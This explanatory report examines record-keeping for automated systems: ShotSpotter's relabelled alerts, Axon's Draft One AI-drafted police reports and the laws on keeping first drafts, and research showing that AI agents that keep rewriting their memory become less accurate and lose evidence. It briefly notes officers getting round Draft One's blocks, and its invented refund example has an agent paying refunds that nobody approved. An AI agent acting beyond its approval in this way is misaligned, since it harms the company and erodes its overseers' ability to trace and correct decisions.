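In *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a jury's rejection of all of Simmons's claims, according to the legal research site Casemine. The decision was a summary order, which sets no precedent. *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, by SoundThinking's chief executive and a colleague (Clark and Dooher), treats the ruling as vindication. The ruling supports their position that a jury may hear this kind of evidence. But the jury was deciding whether the police were liable, and neither the verdict nor the appeal measured how often the company's reviewers are right.

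The company kept a better record in this case than its critics might expect. It preserved the first label, the time of the change, the name of the person who made it and the audio, so the sound could be disputed in two courts and heard by jurors. The record's weak point was the entry "per customer", which shows who wanted the change but not what in the recording justified it.

### How to check the people who change labels

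Sam Klepper, a ShotSpotter executive, told Vice that the company's analysts agree with the machine's classification more than 90% of the time. That figure doesn't show who was right when they disagreed, or how often both were wrong. The machine's label is worth keeping, even if no police officer ever sees it, because an auditor with both labels can pick out the disputed sounds and have other people listen to them. Police departments that don't save the first draft of an AI-written report can't make a similar comparison.

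The published figures don't establish ShotSpotter's error rate. The company has claimed accuracy of up to 97%. In 2017 Greene told a court in San Francisco that "our sales and marketing department, not our engineers" had put together its accuracy guarantee. Klepper replied that Greene was talking about the guarantee in contracts, and that actual accuracy rates come from the detections the company records. Max cites police departments whose officers found no evidence of gunfire in 89% of the investigations that ShotSpotter prompted. But a shooter can leave before the police arrive, and officers can miss a shell casing in the dark, so an investigation that finds nothing doesn't prove that the alarm was false.

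Max argues that the company should have tested its method properly before anyone used it in court. A basic test would play recordings of known gunshots, fireworks and other bangs to reviewers who don't know which is which, then count their mistakes. ShotSpotter answered its critics in 2021 by saying that courts in 20 states had admitted its evidence in more than 190 cases, and that it had prevailed in 11 challenges to its scientific basis. The 2022 clarification by the Associated Press adds the example of a judge in Richmond, California, who excluded ShotSpotter evidence in 2014 but found it admissible three years later, after seeing new evidence. These rulings matter to prosecutors, but they don't measure how often reviewers mistake a firework for a gun.

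An audit would also need the sounds that reviewers rejected. Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) reports that the company says it deletes raw audio every 30 hours unless the audio leads to a confirmed gunshot. If that includes rejected clips, outsiders can look for false alarms but not for missed gunshots. In Rochester, the system first labeled the sound "Helicopter", and the police asked for a search the same night. Under a rule like this, the audio might have been gone if they had asked two days later.

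Privacy is a good reason to delete the audio. Street microphones that record continuously can pick up conversations, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked who can access the data and how long the company stores it. Keeping only short clips of the rejected bangs would be less intrusive, and a random sample of them might be enough to measure how often reviewers miss a real shot.

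Access to data is another obstacle. Chicago council members learned at a June 2026 meeting that the city does not own the data SoundThinking collected there, according to CBS News, in *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council*. Members worried about how they could evaluate the system without the data.

In November 2026, more than 72% of Chicago voters backed a non-binding proposal to resume gunshot detection. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city now plans to test systems from every company on its shortlist, including ShotSpotter's maker. Before the test begins, the city could require its own copy of every alert as the police received it, along with the audio, the machine's label and the reviewer's reason for any change.

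## AI-drafted police reports and the missing first draft

Because ShotSpotter's first alert in the Williams case was preserved, people could later check what had changed. Police departments that use AI to draft their reports have often had no original to check. The best-known product, Draft One, writes a narrative from an officer's body camera audio, and the officer then edits and signs it. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation that found Draft One did not keep the text it had first given the officer.

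A police report is often the only official account of an incident, as Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, and people who were not at the scene rely on it when making decisions about pretrial detention and plea bargains. If an AI-drafted report wrongly states that a suspect confessed, the software may have misread the conversation or the officer may have lied, and a court would treat the two very differently.

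Axon, which makes Draft One, is also the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, according to EFF. *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives the company's own 2026 figures of 600 American departments and 600,000 reports.

### From camera audio to signed report

When an officer stops recording, Axon's software uploads the audio and transcribes it, and within about five minutes the officer can ask for a draft. A version of ChatGPT then writes the narrative from the transcript. It receives no video, so the draft will leave out a broken window that nobody mentioned aloud unless the officer adds it. The software marks some gaps with bracketed placeholders for the officer to fill in.

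The table follows one report through the process. It combines EFF's findings with Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), dated two months before them.

| Step | What happens | What remained afterwards in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The software transcribes the camera's audio | The footage and the transcript |
| Request | The officer picks a recording and enters the type of incident, the level of charge and whether there was an arrest | A log entry with these details, the officer's name and the recording used |
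| Extra details | The officer may dictate facts that the transcript lacks | A note that the officer dictated something, but not the words |
| Draft | The software writes a narrative, and the officer can ask for a longer one, insert it or discard it | No copy of the original draft |
| Editing | The officer fills in the placeholders, corrects mistakes and adds observations | No earlier versions |
| Signature | The officer types a name under a statement that the report is accurate | The final report, and a log entry with the text of the statement |

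Many departments keep their reports in a records system made by a company other than Axon. Their officers edited the draft in a browser tab and pasted the result into that system, and the draft was lost when they closed the tab. Axon's own system, Axon Records, saved a copy to the cloud as soon as the officer inserted the draft. But that copy was the working text of the report, so the officer's edits apparently overwrote it.

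### What EFF found

EFF drew on records from dozens of police agencies, along with Axon's manuals and marketing. Its central finding was that the only way to tell afterwards which words came from the software and which from the officer was to ask the officer. If an officer generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could compare them to see whether the software had interpreted the audio differently each time.

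In this invented example, a shop reports a stolen jacket. An officer tells a man what the shopkeeper saw, and the man says "yeah" several times as he listens. The signed report states that he "admitted taking the jacket". The software may have mistaken a sign of listening for a confession, a risk that EFF raises, or the officer may have changed a neutral sentence into a damaging one. The footage shows that the report is wrong, but not whether the software or the officer introduced the error.

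Axon did provide logs, but they contained none of the draft's text. They recorded only that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. The time between the request and the signature still puts an upper limit on how long the officer spent checking the draft. A supervisor can also see when the software refused to draft a report for a blocked type of incident and the officer then entered a different type to get around the block.

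Some departments could not list their AI-drafted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that the reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. In Frederick, Colorado, the police had to ask Axon, which tracked the reports internally and exported a list for them.

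EFF overstated its case when it wrote that Axon's software had no feature for exporting a list of all the officers who had used Draft One. The May 2025 guide explains how to export the activity of all users in Axon Evidence, the company's footage storage system, and filter it for Draft One requests. The feature was new and did not cover Axon Records. It also counted only how often officers used the software, so EFF's main finding stands.

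### Axon's reason and its safeguards

EFF quotes an Axon product manager who told a roundtable that the company did not store the original draft "by design". He said "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and lawyers. Prosecutors have to disclose certain evidence to the defence, and a stored draft would be one more document to find, review and perhaps hand over. The user guide gives a more neutral reason, which is to prevent copies of reports from building up outside the department's records system.

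Another Axon employee argued that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every draft. The comparison has some force, because few people would want officers to keep every half-finished sentence. EFF answers that a word-processed report has one author, while Draft One adds text from a second party whose accuracy is in question. EFF's argument is better, because a lawyer can't question the software in court about why it wrote a sentence, as they could an officer.

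Axon was set up to study how officers corrected its software, while a defence lawyer could not find out what an officer had corrected in a client's case. In its *FAQ* (2025), dated 26 June, Axon describes using a language model to compare each generated draft with the submitted report and summarise the officer's changes. It removes personal details and may keep the summaries for up to seven years, and departments can withdraw. The process doesn't require a permanent copy of each draft.

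The safeguards are meant to make officers read what they sign. Before copying or submitting a report, an officer must type her name under a statement that she has reviewed it. The standard wording also includes that she is willing to testify to its accuracy. She cannot submit a report that has unfilled placeholders. By default, officers cannot use Draft One for felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, but a department can lift both restrictions.

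Departments can also plant absurd sentences in each draft, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and the officer must delete them before submitting the report. Deleting them shows that she looked for nonsense, but not that she checked whether the man in the shop really confessed, because a plausible error is much harder to spot than an absurd one.

Another optional setting requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement by reordering sentences without correcting anything. If the draft is already accurate, the officer might have to rewrite correct sentences to reach the required percentage. Axon told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

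### California's law and Utah's

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663. It covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. For as long as a police department keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video and audio footage used.

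The report must name every AI program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The software company may not sell the department's information but may access it to fix faults or improve the system.

The law also provides that a draft "shall not constitute an officer's statement". Suppose a draft includes a confession that the officer knows never happened, and she deletes it. A lawyer should not be able to present the deleted sentence as her earlier account, which is fair because she never wrote or endorsed it. But the provision doesn't make the draft secret or settle when prosecutors must give it to the defence.

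An earlier version of the California bill would have required departments to keep every draft made before the final report. According to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobbying group, objected to the work and legal liability this would create and welcomed the narrower final text. Storing the extra text would cost little compared with storing video, though reviewing it for court would take more effort. But the narrower law leaves a gap if an officer rejects one draft and uses another, because it defines the first draft as the "initial" narrative produced solely by AI, which may not be the one the officer edited.

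The law requires the audit trail to identify the footage but does not require departments to keep it, although the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* describes the law as requiring this. If a department deletes the footage under its usual schedule, it will still have the draft and the final report but nothing to check them against. The law also does not require the trail to include the version of the AI model or anything the officer dictated to it.

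The Utah Legislature's earlier *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires less. Police departments must have a policy on generative AI. Any report written wholly or partly with such software must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that she has read and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not mention drafts, so in Utah the man accused of stealing the jacket would learn that AI had helped to write the report, but he would have no right under this law to a record of what the AI wrote.

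### What Axon keeps now

When EFF published its investigation, it argued that Draft One could not comply with the California bill because it did not keep first drafts. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, now describes a setting for keeping them, which Axon scheduled for December 2025. The setting is off by default so that Axon doesn't start storing drafts before a department has updated its own rules, and it is available only to American police.

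With the setting on, Axon saves the narrative as the officer saw it before inserting it into the report. It doesn't save the edited versions in between, but anyone with the saved draft and the final report can compare the two. An administrator can download the draft as plain text, and the log now records when someone downloads or deletes a draft. Axon still doesn't store what the officer typed or dictated to guide the draft, although the log records that the officer added something.

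The table shows how much this would help in the case of the stolen jacket.

| How "admitted taking the jacket" got into the report | Records in mid-2025 | Records with the new setting on |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread "yeah", and the officer left the sentence in | The final report, and a log entry for the request | The saved draft contains the sentence |
| The draft said only that he answered "yeah", and the officer changed it | The same | The saved draft has the neutral wording, so the change came later |
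| The first draft was neutral, but the officer asked for a longer version, which had the false sentence, and inserted that | No text of either version | Unclear, because the guide doesn't specify whether Axon keeps a version the officer replaced |
| The officer dictated "he admitted it", and the software wrote it into the draft | The same, with a note that she dictated something | The saved draft contains the sentence, but the dictated words are gone |

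The last row matters most because the saved draft would make the false confession look like the software's mistake, although it came from the officer. The log would show that she had dictated something but not what, so she could say it was about the colour of the jacket. Keeping the dictated text with the draft would show what she dictated.

A department can have Axon delete drafts automatically when it deletes the footage. This option would break California's rule if the department keeps reports longer than footage, and Axon advises departments in that position against it. If a court orders part of a report sealed and the department redacts the narrative in Axon Records, the software deletes the whole original draft unless someone has already downloaded it.

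Another company document from 2026, Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, describes a feature that compares drafts with final reports to learn each department's preferred style. The feature deletes its temporary copies within six hours, while the original drafts and final reports "remain unchanged in their source systems". This most likely means only that the comparison doesn't alter the originals, not that Axon now keeps every draft. The statement gives no retention period and does not override the user guide, under which departments must switch retention on.

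Police outside the United States may therefore still have no saved drafts. In December 2026, Axon announced that police in Grande Prairie, Alberta, were deploying Draft One. They can't use the setting that saves drafts unless Axon has extended it to Canada since May.

### How police, prosecutors and courts responded

Police in Fresno, California, were using Draft One when the governor signed the new law. A spokesman told KVPR that the software already produced the required audit trail and that the department was working with its vendor on how to store the first draft.

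San Diego's police were more cautious, at least at first. A December 2025 memo told officers that the department did not authorise any generative AI program for writing reports. Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* explains that the order applied to tools the department had not approved, and it had not yet approved any. On 31 July 2026 the department asked companies for information about software that could help officers write reports, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million. A spokesperson called this an "exploration phase" and cited staff shortages. If San Diego buys such a system, it will have to keep the first drafts.

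Some prosecutors have refused AI-drafted reports. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced in September 2024 that it would not accept them because it was worried that officers might miss invented details. Connecticut's prosecutors imposed a moratorium in 2026. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, advises departments to consult their prosecutors before buying the software. He also warns that differences between a draft and the final report could matter a great deal in court if the draft contains something that helps the defendant.

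In November 2026, two rulings in Maricopa County, Arizona, showed that disclosing AI use may not be enough. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes the case of a driver arrested on suspicion of drunk driving. The state trooper had used Truleo, another AI tool, and a note at the end of his statement said the facts were based solely on the officer's account. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel ordered the driver's release. The trooper's original account was not in the file, so Fenzel could not tell which parts of the statement the AI had written.

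In the other case, an officer in the town of Gilbert used Draft One to report a domestic disturbance and included Axon's standard acknowledgement. Fenzel found enough evidence to support the misdemeanour charges, but gave the narrative limited weight because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge because the narrative did not show that the alleged victim feared immediate injury.

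Utah's disclaimer would not have helped Fenzel in either case, since both reports already disclosed the use of AI. In the Gilbert case, a saved first draft would have shown him how much of the narrative the officer changed. In the drunk-driving case, he wanted the account the trooper gave the software, and California's law does not clearly require departments to keep it.

### What saved drafts would let researchers test

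Research on AI-drafted reports has mostly compared finished reports. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial of the Draft One software covering 85 officers and 755 reports, found no significant reduction in writing time.

In a 2026 experiment, University of South Carolina criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams and his colleagues asked 92 police supervisors to rate the quality of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without telling them which ones involved AI. The qualities they rated included clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness, according to the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group. Overall ratings did not differ reliably between the AI-assisted reports and the others, but the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time).

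This is a warning sign rather than proof. The experiment tested several qualities, which made it more likely that at least one would reach significance by chance. It used only 80 reports, so a few poor AI-assisted ones could also account for some of the difference. A supervisor's rating also measures only how accurate a report seems, and verifying its accuracy requires checking it against the footage or other evidence.

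The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports as less complete, which is expected because the software works from a transcript. But they approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22%. Relying on sergeants to notice what AI has left out is therefore a weak safeguard.

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) reports better results for a system that drafts reports from automatic transcripts, in a test by the system's own developers. In a double-blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, experts scored the AI-assisted reports higher for terminology (4.20 versus 3.97 out of 5) and coherence (4.05 versus 3.75). Differences in completeness, neutrality and objectivity were not significant. Both studies could be right, since a report can read more smoothly and still contain more mistakes.

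Neither comparison shows how the errors got into the reports. Suppose researchers check 100 signed reports against the footage and find 30 false statements. With the original drafts, they might learn that the software had made 60 errors, that the officers had corrected 42 of them (70%) and missed 18, and that the officers had added 12 of their own. The signed reports would look the same if the software had made only 20 errors and the officers had corrected 2 of them (10%), leaving the same 18. Better transcription might be the priority in the first case, and better review in the second.

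Saved drafts could also show whether officers check less carefully over time. Atstupenas fears that an officer will read the first few drafts closely and then stop checking after dozens of good ones. Researchers could compare how many errors the officer catches in the fifth report and in the fiftieth. Counting changed words would not be enough, because Axon's new feature adapts drafts to each department's style, so officers would make fewer edits even if they read every line.

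Researchers could test what the software leaves out by looking for facts that are visible in the footage but nobody mentioned aloud, then checking whether the officer added them. They could also generate new drafts from old recordings to see how much the wording varies, though a new draft can't show what an officer received at the time.

ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) describes a 90-day trial of Draft One that began on 1 October 2026. The department plans to track overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend on reports, but the published list doesn't include any measure of accuracy. If the department has turned on draft retention, researchers could still check a sample of the drafts against the footage after the trial ends.

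## What happens when AI agents rewrite their own memory

When an AI agent rewrites its own notes, there may be no check like the signature an officer must put on a report written with Draft One. In consolidation, software merges, summarises or rewrites many stored memories into fewer, more general ones, and the agent later acts on the result. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that agents that kept rewriting their notes could end up doing worse than agents with no notes. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked memories against the conversations they came from, and about a fifth still lacked support after a wide search.

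### Why agents consolidate

A language model works only from the text it receives, called its context. An agent's context grows with every step, because the software adds each action and its result. Long contexts take more computation to process, and models are worse at using details from far back in them. Agent software therefore shortens the context from time to time, a process called compaction. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses while a language model writes a summary, the summary replaces the original context, and the agent continues. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) names two widely used coding agents that work this way, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

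A long task can involve several compactions. According to *RECAP* (2026), each one summarises the previous summary along with whatever has happened since, so an early detail lasts only if every summary keeps it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) warns that an agent can lose limits on the task, or the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. In a real session, many of the user's instructions exist only in the conversation being summarised. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts and found that most ask the summarising model for decisions and next steps, so a summary can also add plans that the model made up. The agent can't tell these plans from facts it established during the task.

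Compaction keeps a single task going, while a memory store carries information between tasks or sessions. Consolidating a memory store saves space, as compaction does, but it is also meant to help the agent learn. If a coding agent has fixed five similar bugs, one note on how to fix that kind of bug is shorter than five logs and might also help with a sixth bug that doesn't exactly match any of the first five.

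### One rewrite, step by step

Zhang and colleagues print a complete memory rewrite from one of their runs. The agent was solving puzzles in the style of the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after a change, and the agent has to write a program that makes the same change. Before the rewrite, the agent's memory held one general lesson, about joining two grids side by side, and the logs of three solved puzzles. The rewrite went as follows.

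1. Retrieve: the software gave the language model the lesson and the three logs.
2. Compare: the model found that two of the logs shared a plan, which was to find a large rectangular frame and keep only what was inside it. It chose to turn these two into lessons.
3. Merge or replace: the software asked for a complete new list of lessons. The model could keep an old lesson, merge it with the new evidence or write a fresh one. Any old lesson that it didn't mention would disappear. The model wrote two lessons about frames and left out the one about joining grids.
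4. Store: the new list replaced the old one, and the software removed the two logs from the agent's memory. The prompt describes such logs as "CONSUMED".

The agent lost the lesson about joining grids because the model didn't list it. Nobody decided to delete it, and nothing in the new evidence contradicted it. The agent could also no longer check the new lessons against the two logs.

Other losses happen over several rewrites. In one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first version of a lesson about frames covered puzzles in which the objects inside the frame are also mirrored. A later version left out the mirroring and included a step for recolouring the objects. The last version left out the recolouring too and included a step for moving them. Each version reads like a sensible lesson, and only a comparison of all three shows that the lesson had once covered mirroring and recolouring and lost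 both.

### What repeated rewriting did to accuracy

In the simplest test, the researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions to learn from, so bad source material could not explain a poor result. In one condition, the model wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single pass. In the other, it updated its lessons after every puzzle and went through the whole set ten times. It then tried the same 19 puzzles again with its lessons in view. With the single-pass lessons it still scored 100%. With the repeatedly updated lessons it scored 52.6%, or 10 out of 19. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives 54% as the share that the model still solved.)

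The gap was smaller when the researchers repeated the test ten times, with the single-pass lessons averaging 70.0% and the repeatedly updated ones 55.8%. The starting score of 100% is also a little misleading, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. A model may fail a puzzle it has solved before, so a fresh attempt would probably have scored below 100% even without memory.

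A larger version of the test gives a better estimate. It consisted of ten complete runs on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. An epoch is one pass through all the puzzles.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Consolidated memory after 1 epoch | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Consolidated memory after 10 epochs | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

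The way the researchers selected the puzzles still raises accuracy in the "no memory" row, but not in the other two rows. Accuracy fell by almost 17 points between those two, although the puzzles and their solutions stayed the same.

After one epoch, average accuracy had dropped only three points from the 58.5% the model scored without memory, but the model failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. It must therefore have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons had made the model more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. A developer who watched only the average might have thought the memory harmless.

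These tests used a fixed procedure for updating the lessons. The researchers also let OpenCode, a general coding agent, inspect, revise or delete anything in its memory. They tested it with each of four language models on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
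| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Even at its peak, GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from its memory, and it ended 10 points below its no-memory score. Claude Sonnet 5 still had an 8-point benefit at the end, so the paper's caption is wrong that every model fell to its no-memory level or lower. Each of the 50 puzzles counts for 2 points, and the best of several scores is partly luck, so some decline from the peak was likely anyway. The peaks came early, after 32 steps for GPT-5.5 and between 64 and 128 for the others, so a short trial of a memory system could easily end before the decline.

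Zhang and colleagues tested other explanations too. Padding the context to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so long prompts were not the main cause. A weak prompt accounted for some of the loss. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with a badly degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the winning prompt did so by telling the model to treat its stored lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning. The researchers also tried seven published memory systems on simulated apps, a shopping site and science experiments. Every system's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting, but the size of the drop varied widely. LangMem, for example, didn't decline at all on the shopping site with Claude Sonnet 5.

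### The control that kept the episodes

If the experience itself were unhelpful, no way of storing it would work. To check this, the researchers gave some agents the episodes without any general lessons. An episode records what the agent did in one attempt at a task and what happened. In the tests on simulated environments, the software shortened each episode separately but never merged episodes.

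This simple method did well in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where the small model GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with the full set of episodes. With three published systems that distil lessons from the same episodes, it completed between 57.1% and 75.3%. But on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with one of the lesson-writing systems and at most 70% with episodes.

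The researchers changed the update procedure one part at a time to find out what lowered accuracy on the puzzles. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy on 50 new puzzles after it had learned from 400 others, with an update after each one.

| What the memory contained or allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could only add to, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
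| Lessons that it could add or delete but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons that it could only add to, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Solved puzzles with their code, and no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting came out worst of the five kinds of memory. The paper calls it the most damaging single step, but the figures are less clear. Banning rewriting, with no other change, raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which is no more than accuracy usually varied between runs with rewriting. Also hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20 points. That suggests much of the harm came from the model reading its own flawed lessons while it wrote new ones, which carried mistakes forward. Even with the earlier lessons hidden, the model scored below the 76.6% it reached with the solved puzzles, so it lost some information when it first turned a solution into a lesson.

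Some agents in the study could choose whether to keep an episode, delete it or turn it into a lesson. They mostly kept episodes and wrote few lessons. According to the abstract, they were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time. The repeated runs in the appendix are less consistent. When agents updated after every puzzle, those with a choice scored 49.0% and those without scored 43.2%. When they updated after every eight puzzles, the scores were 39.8% and 47.8%. The advantage of letting an agent decide therefore seems to depend on the set-up, while the advantage of having the episodes available is much better supported.

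### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

The paper identifies three faults in the lessons themselves.

One problem is grouping experiences that don't belong together. The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for which objects to change. A model that had to consolidate at every step often combined puzzles from different families. In one run, the lesson it wrote from a puzzle about frames also included an instruction to find a shape outside the frame that matched one inside, then mark the centre of the one inside. No family had that rule. Models can sort the families correctly if they have time. An agent that was free to postpone consolidation kept examples of all six, but only after 568 puzzles.

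Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, lessons from tasks where the agent only had to move an object misled it in tasks where it had to clean the object first. Rewriting can also make a lesson too vague to use. In a run with GPT-5-mini, one lesson initially referred to the "max size" of the objects, but fifty rewrites later it referred to "a derived per-object numeric attribute".

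An overly broad lesson can be worse than no lesson. In a run much like the 19-puzzle test, GPT-5.4 ended up with a single lesson, which was to find a frame, keep the objects inside it and hollow them out. It then got a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, the model wrote a program that was right on all 10 test grids. With the lesson in view, it wrote a program that looked for a frame and got all 10 wrong.

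The third fault is overfitting, which happens when the experiences are too similar. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from one family, its lessons came to describe the details of those puzzles instead of the method for solving them. The model could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

### Why keeping everything in view is not enough

Zhang and colleagues don't recommend that agents keep all their episodes forever, because raw history grows for as long as the agent is in use, and old episodes are hard to combine into an approach to a new problem. In their own experiments, the model couldn't avoid duplicates when it couldn't see its earlier lessons. With updates after every eight puzzles, it accumulated almost five times as many entries as the version that could see them, and the text eventually exceeded the model's context.

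The model did better when it consolidated less often. Its accuracy was 59.0% when it rewrote its lessons after every 32 puzzles, compared with 43.2% when it rewrote them after each one. Seeing more examples at once made it better at recognising which ones belonged together. Accuracy was still well below the 76.6% for the solved puzzles. The researchers therefore suggest keeping the episodes as evidence, writing general lessons selectively, and linking each lesson to the episodes behind it.

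Stored episodes can also contain errors. The ones in the puzzle test contained correct solutions, but an agent at work often has to store its own answers without knowing whether they are right. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a store that agents could add to but not delete from. At each step, an agent read a few records, answered a question and added its answer as a new record. Some of the initial records were false. In most runs, false records ended up as either a small share of the store or almost all of it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took over in all 20 runs. Labelling records with their origin made no difference unless the labels reliably indicated whether a record was true.

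The test conditions were artificial. In many runs, 90% of the records were false at the start, although takeovers were most common when half were false. The agent also drew records at random, whereas many real systems rank them by relevance. Switching to a search that ranked by relevance changed the takeover rate by 50 percentage points. The tests show that an agent can fill an append-only store with its own mistakes, but not how often this happens in practice.

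### Whether a memory follows from its sources

The puzzles have right answers, so a bad lesson shows up as a wrong solution. Memories of conversations are harder to test. Liu and Zhao took 400 memories that language models had written from two public collections of long conversations, 200 each from LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. Every memory came with the passages its writer had listed as sources. The researchers asked whether those passages supported the whole memory, including any claim about timing or cause. They then asked again after adding as many as 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation.

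| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Memories whose citations were not sufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that gained support from the wider history | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All memories supported by citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All memories supported after the wider search | 79.5% | 77.0% |

So most of the memories that looked unsupported were sound but had incomplete citations. Some of the rest may be sound too, because the search covered only part of each conversation and could have missed a relevant passage.

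Other memories were clearly wrong. In one conversation, a man called Tim said he was learning the violin. When asked how long he had been playing the piano again, he said about four months. The stored memory was that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. Each part came from something Tim had said, and the passages cited for the memory appeared to support it. The researchers found the mistake only when they looked at the wider history. In another case, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, but the stored memory was that she was already building it.

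An obvious safeguard is to have a second language model check each memory before the software stores it. The researchers tested three open models as checkers on the 391 memories for which they had a clear verdict. Depending on the model and the method, the checkers accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories. With access to the wider history, all three kept more of the sound memories that had incomplete citations, but two of them also accepted more of the unsupported ones.

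A sound memory often combines facts from several parts of a conversation, so the checker has to combine them too. But if each fact is plausible, it may also accept a connection between them that nobody made. Liu and Zhao call this the "distributed-evidence paradox". In a controlled test, they scattered the facts behind an invalid memory across a conversation, and the model Qwen caught fewer than one in ten with a general check. When they replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant passages of the same length, the model accepted at most about 10% of the invalid memories, compared with 65% to 88% before, so the length of the text was not the problem.

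A developer who makes checking stricter could end up with a memory that rejects most of what it should keep. The researchers asked the models to verify four additional true statements along with each supported memory. The share of these memories that Gemma accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. For Llama it fell from 97.4% to 35.5%, and for Qwen it hardly changed.

Errors also seem to build up when software rewrites memories repeatedly. When Gemma first extracted memories, 8.4% of them had the wrong time for an event, and 15.8% confused what someone had planned or might do with what had happened. By the fourth round of rewriting, the figures were 69.7% and 78.1%. Liu and Zhao caution that other conditions changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Language models also made most of the study's verdicts, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of the sample they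 checked. All three checkers were mid-sized open models, and stronger ones might do better.

### Worse answers and missing evidence

Both papers are mainly about whether an agent can rely on its memory in future. Rewriting memory may also remove the evidence of why the agent acted, which someone investigating a past decision would need. A memory system can cause either problem without the other.

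In this invented example, an agent refunds a customer on 2 March for the unused months of her annual plan. It stores a note that a manager, Mr Osei, approved this as an exception after a service failure. In April the software merges the note with others into a general rule. A careful rule would be "refund unused months only if a manager approves", but a careless merge could drop the approval condition and leave "refund unused months on annual plans".

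| | The software keeps the March note | The software deletes the March note |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rule | Later refunds are right, and the company can explain the one in March | Later refunds are right, but the company can't show who approved the one in March |
| Careless rule | The agent makes refunds that nobody approved, but staff can trace the rule to the note and correct it | The agent makes refunds that nobody approved, and staff can't find out where the rule came from |

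The puzzle experiments show how useful the original material can be. In a run of 200 puzzles, GPT-5.4 stored a detailed lesson about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, although no puzzle in the set involved anything of the kind. The researchers traced the lesson to a line that kept appearing in the model's failed programs and that the model had mistaken for a deliberate technique. They could trace it because they had saved the failed programs and a copy of the memory after each rewrite, while the agent had only the finished lesson.

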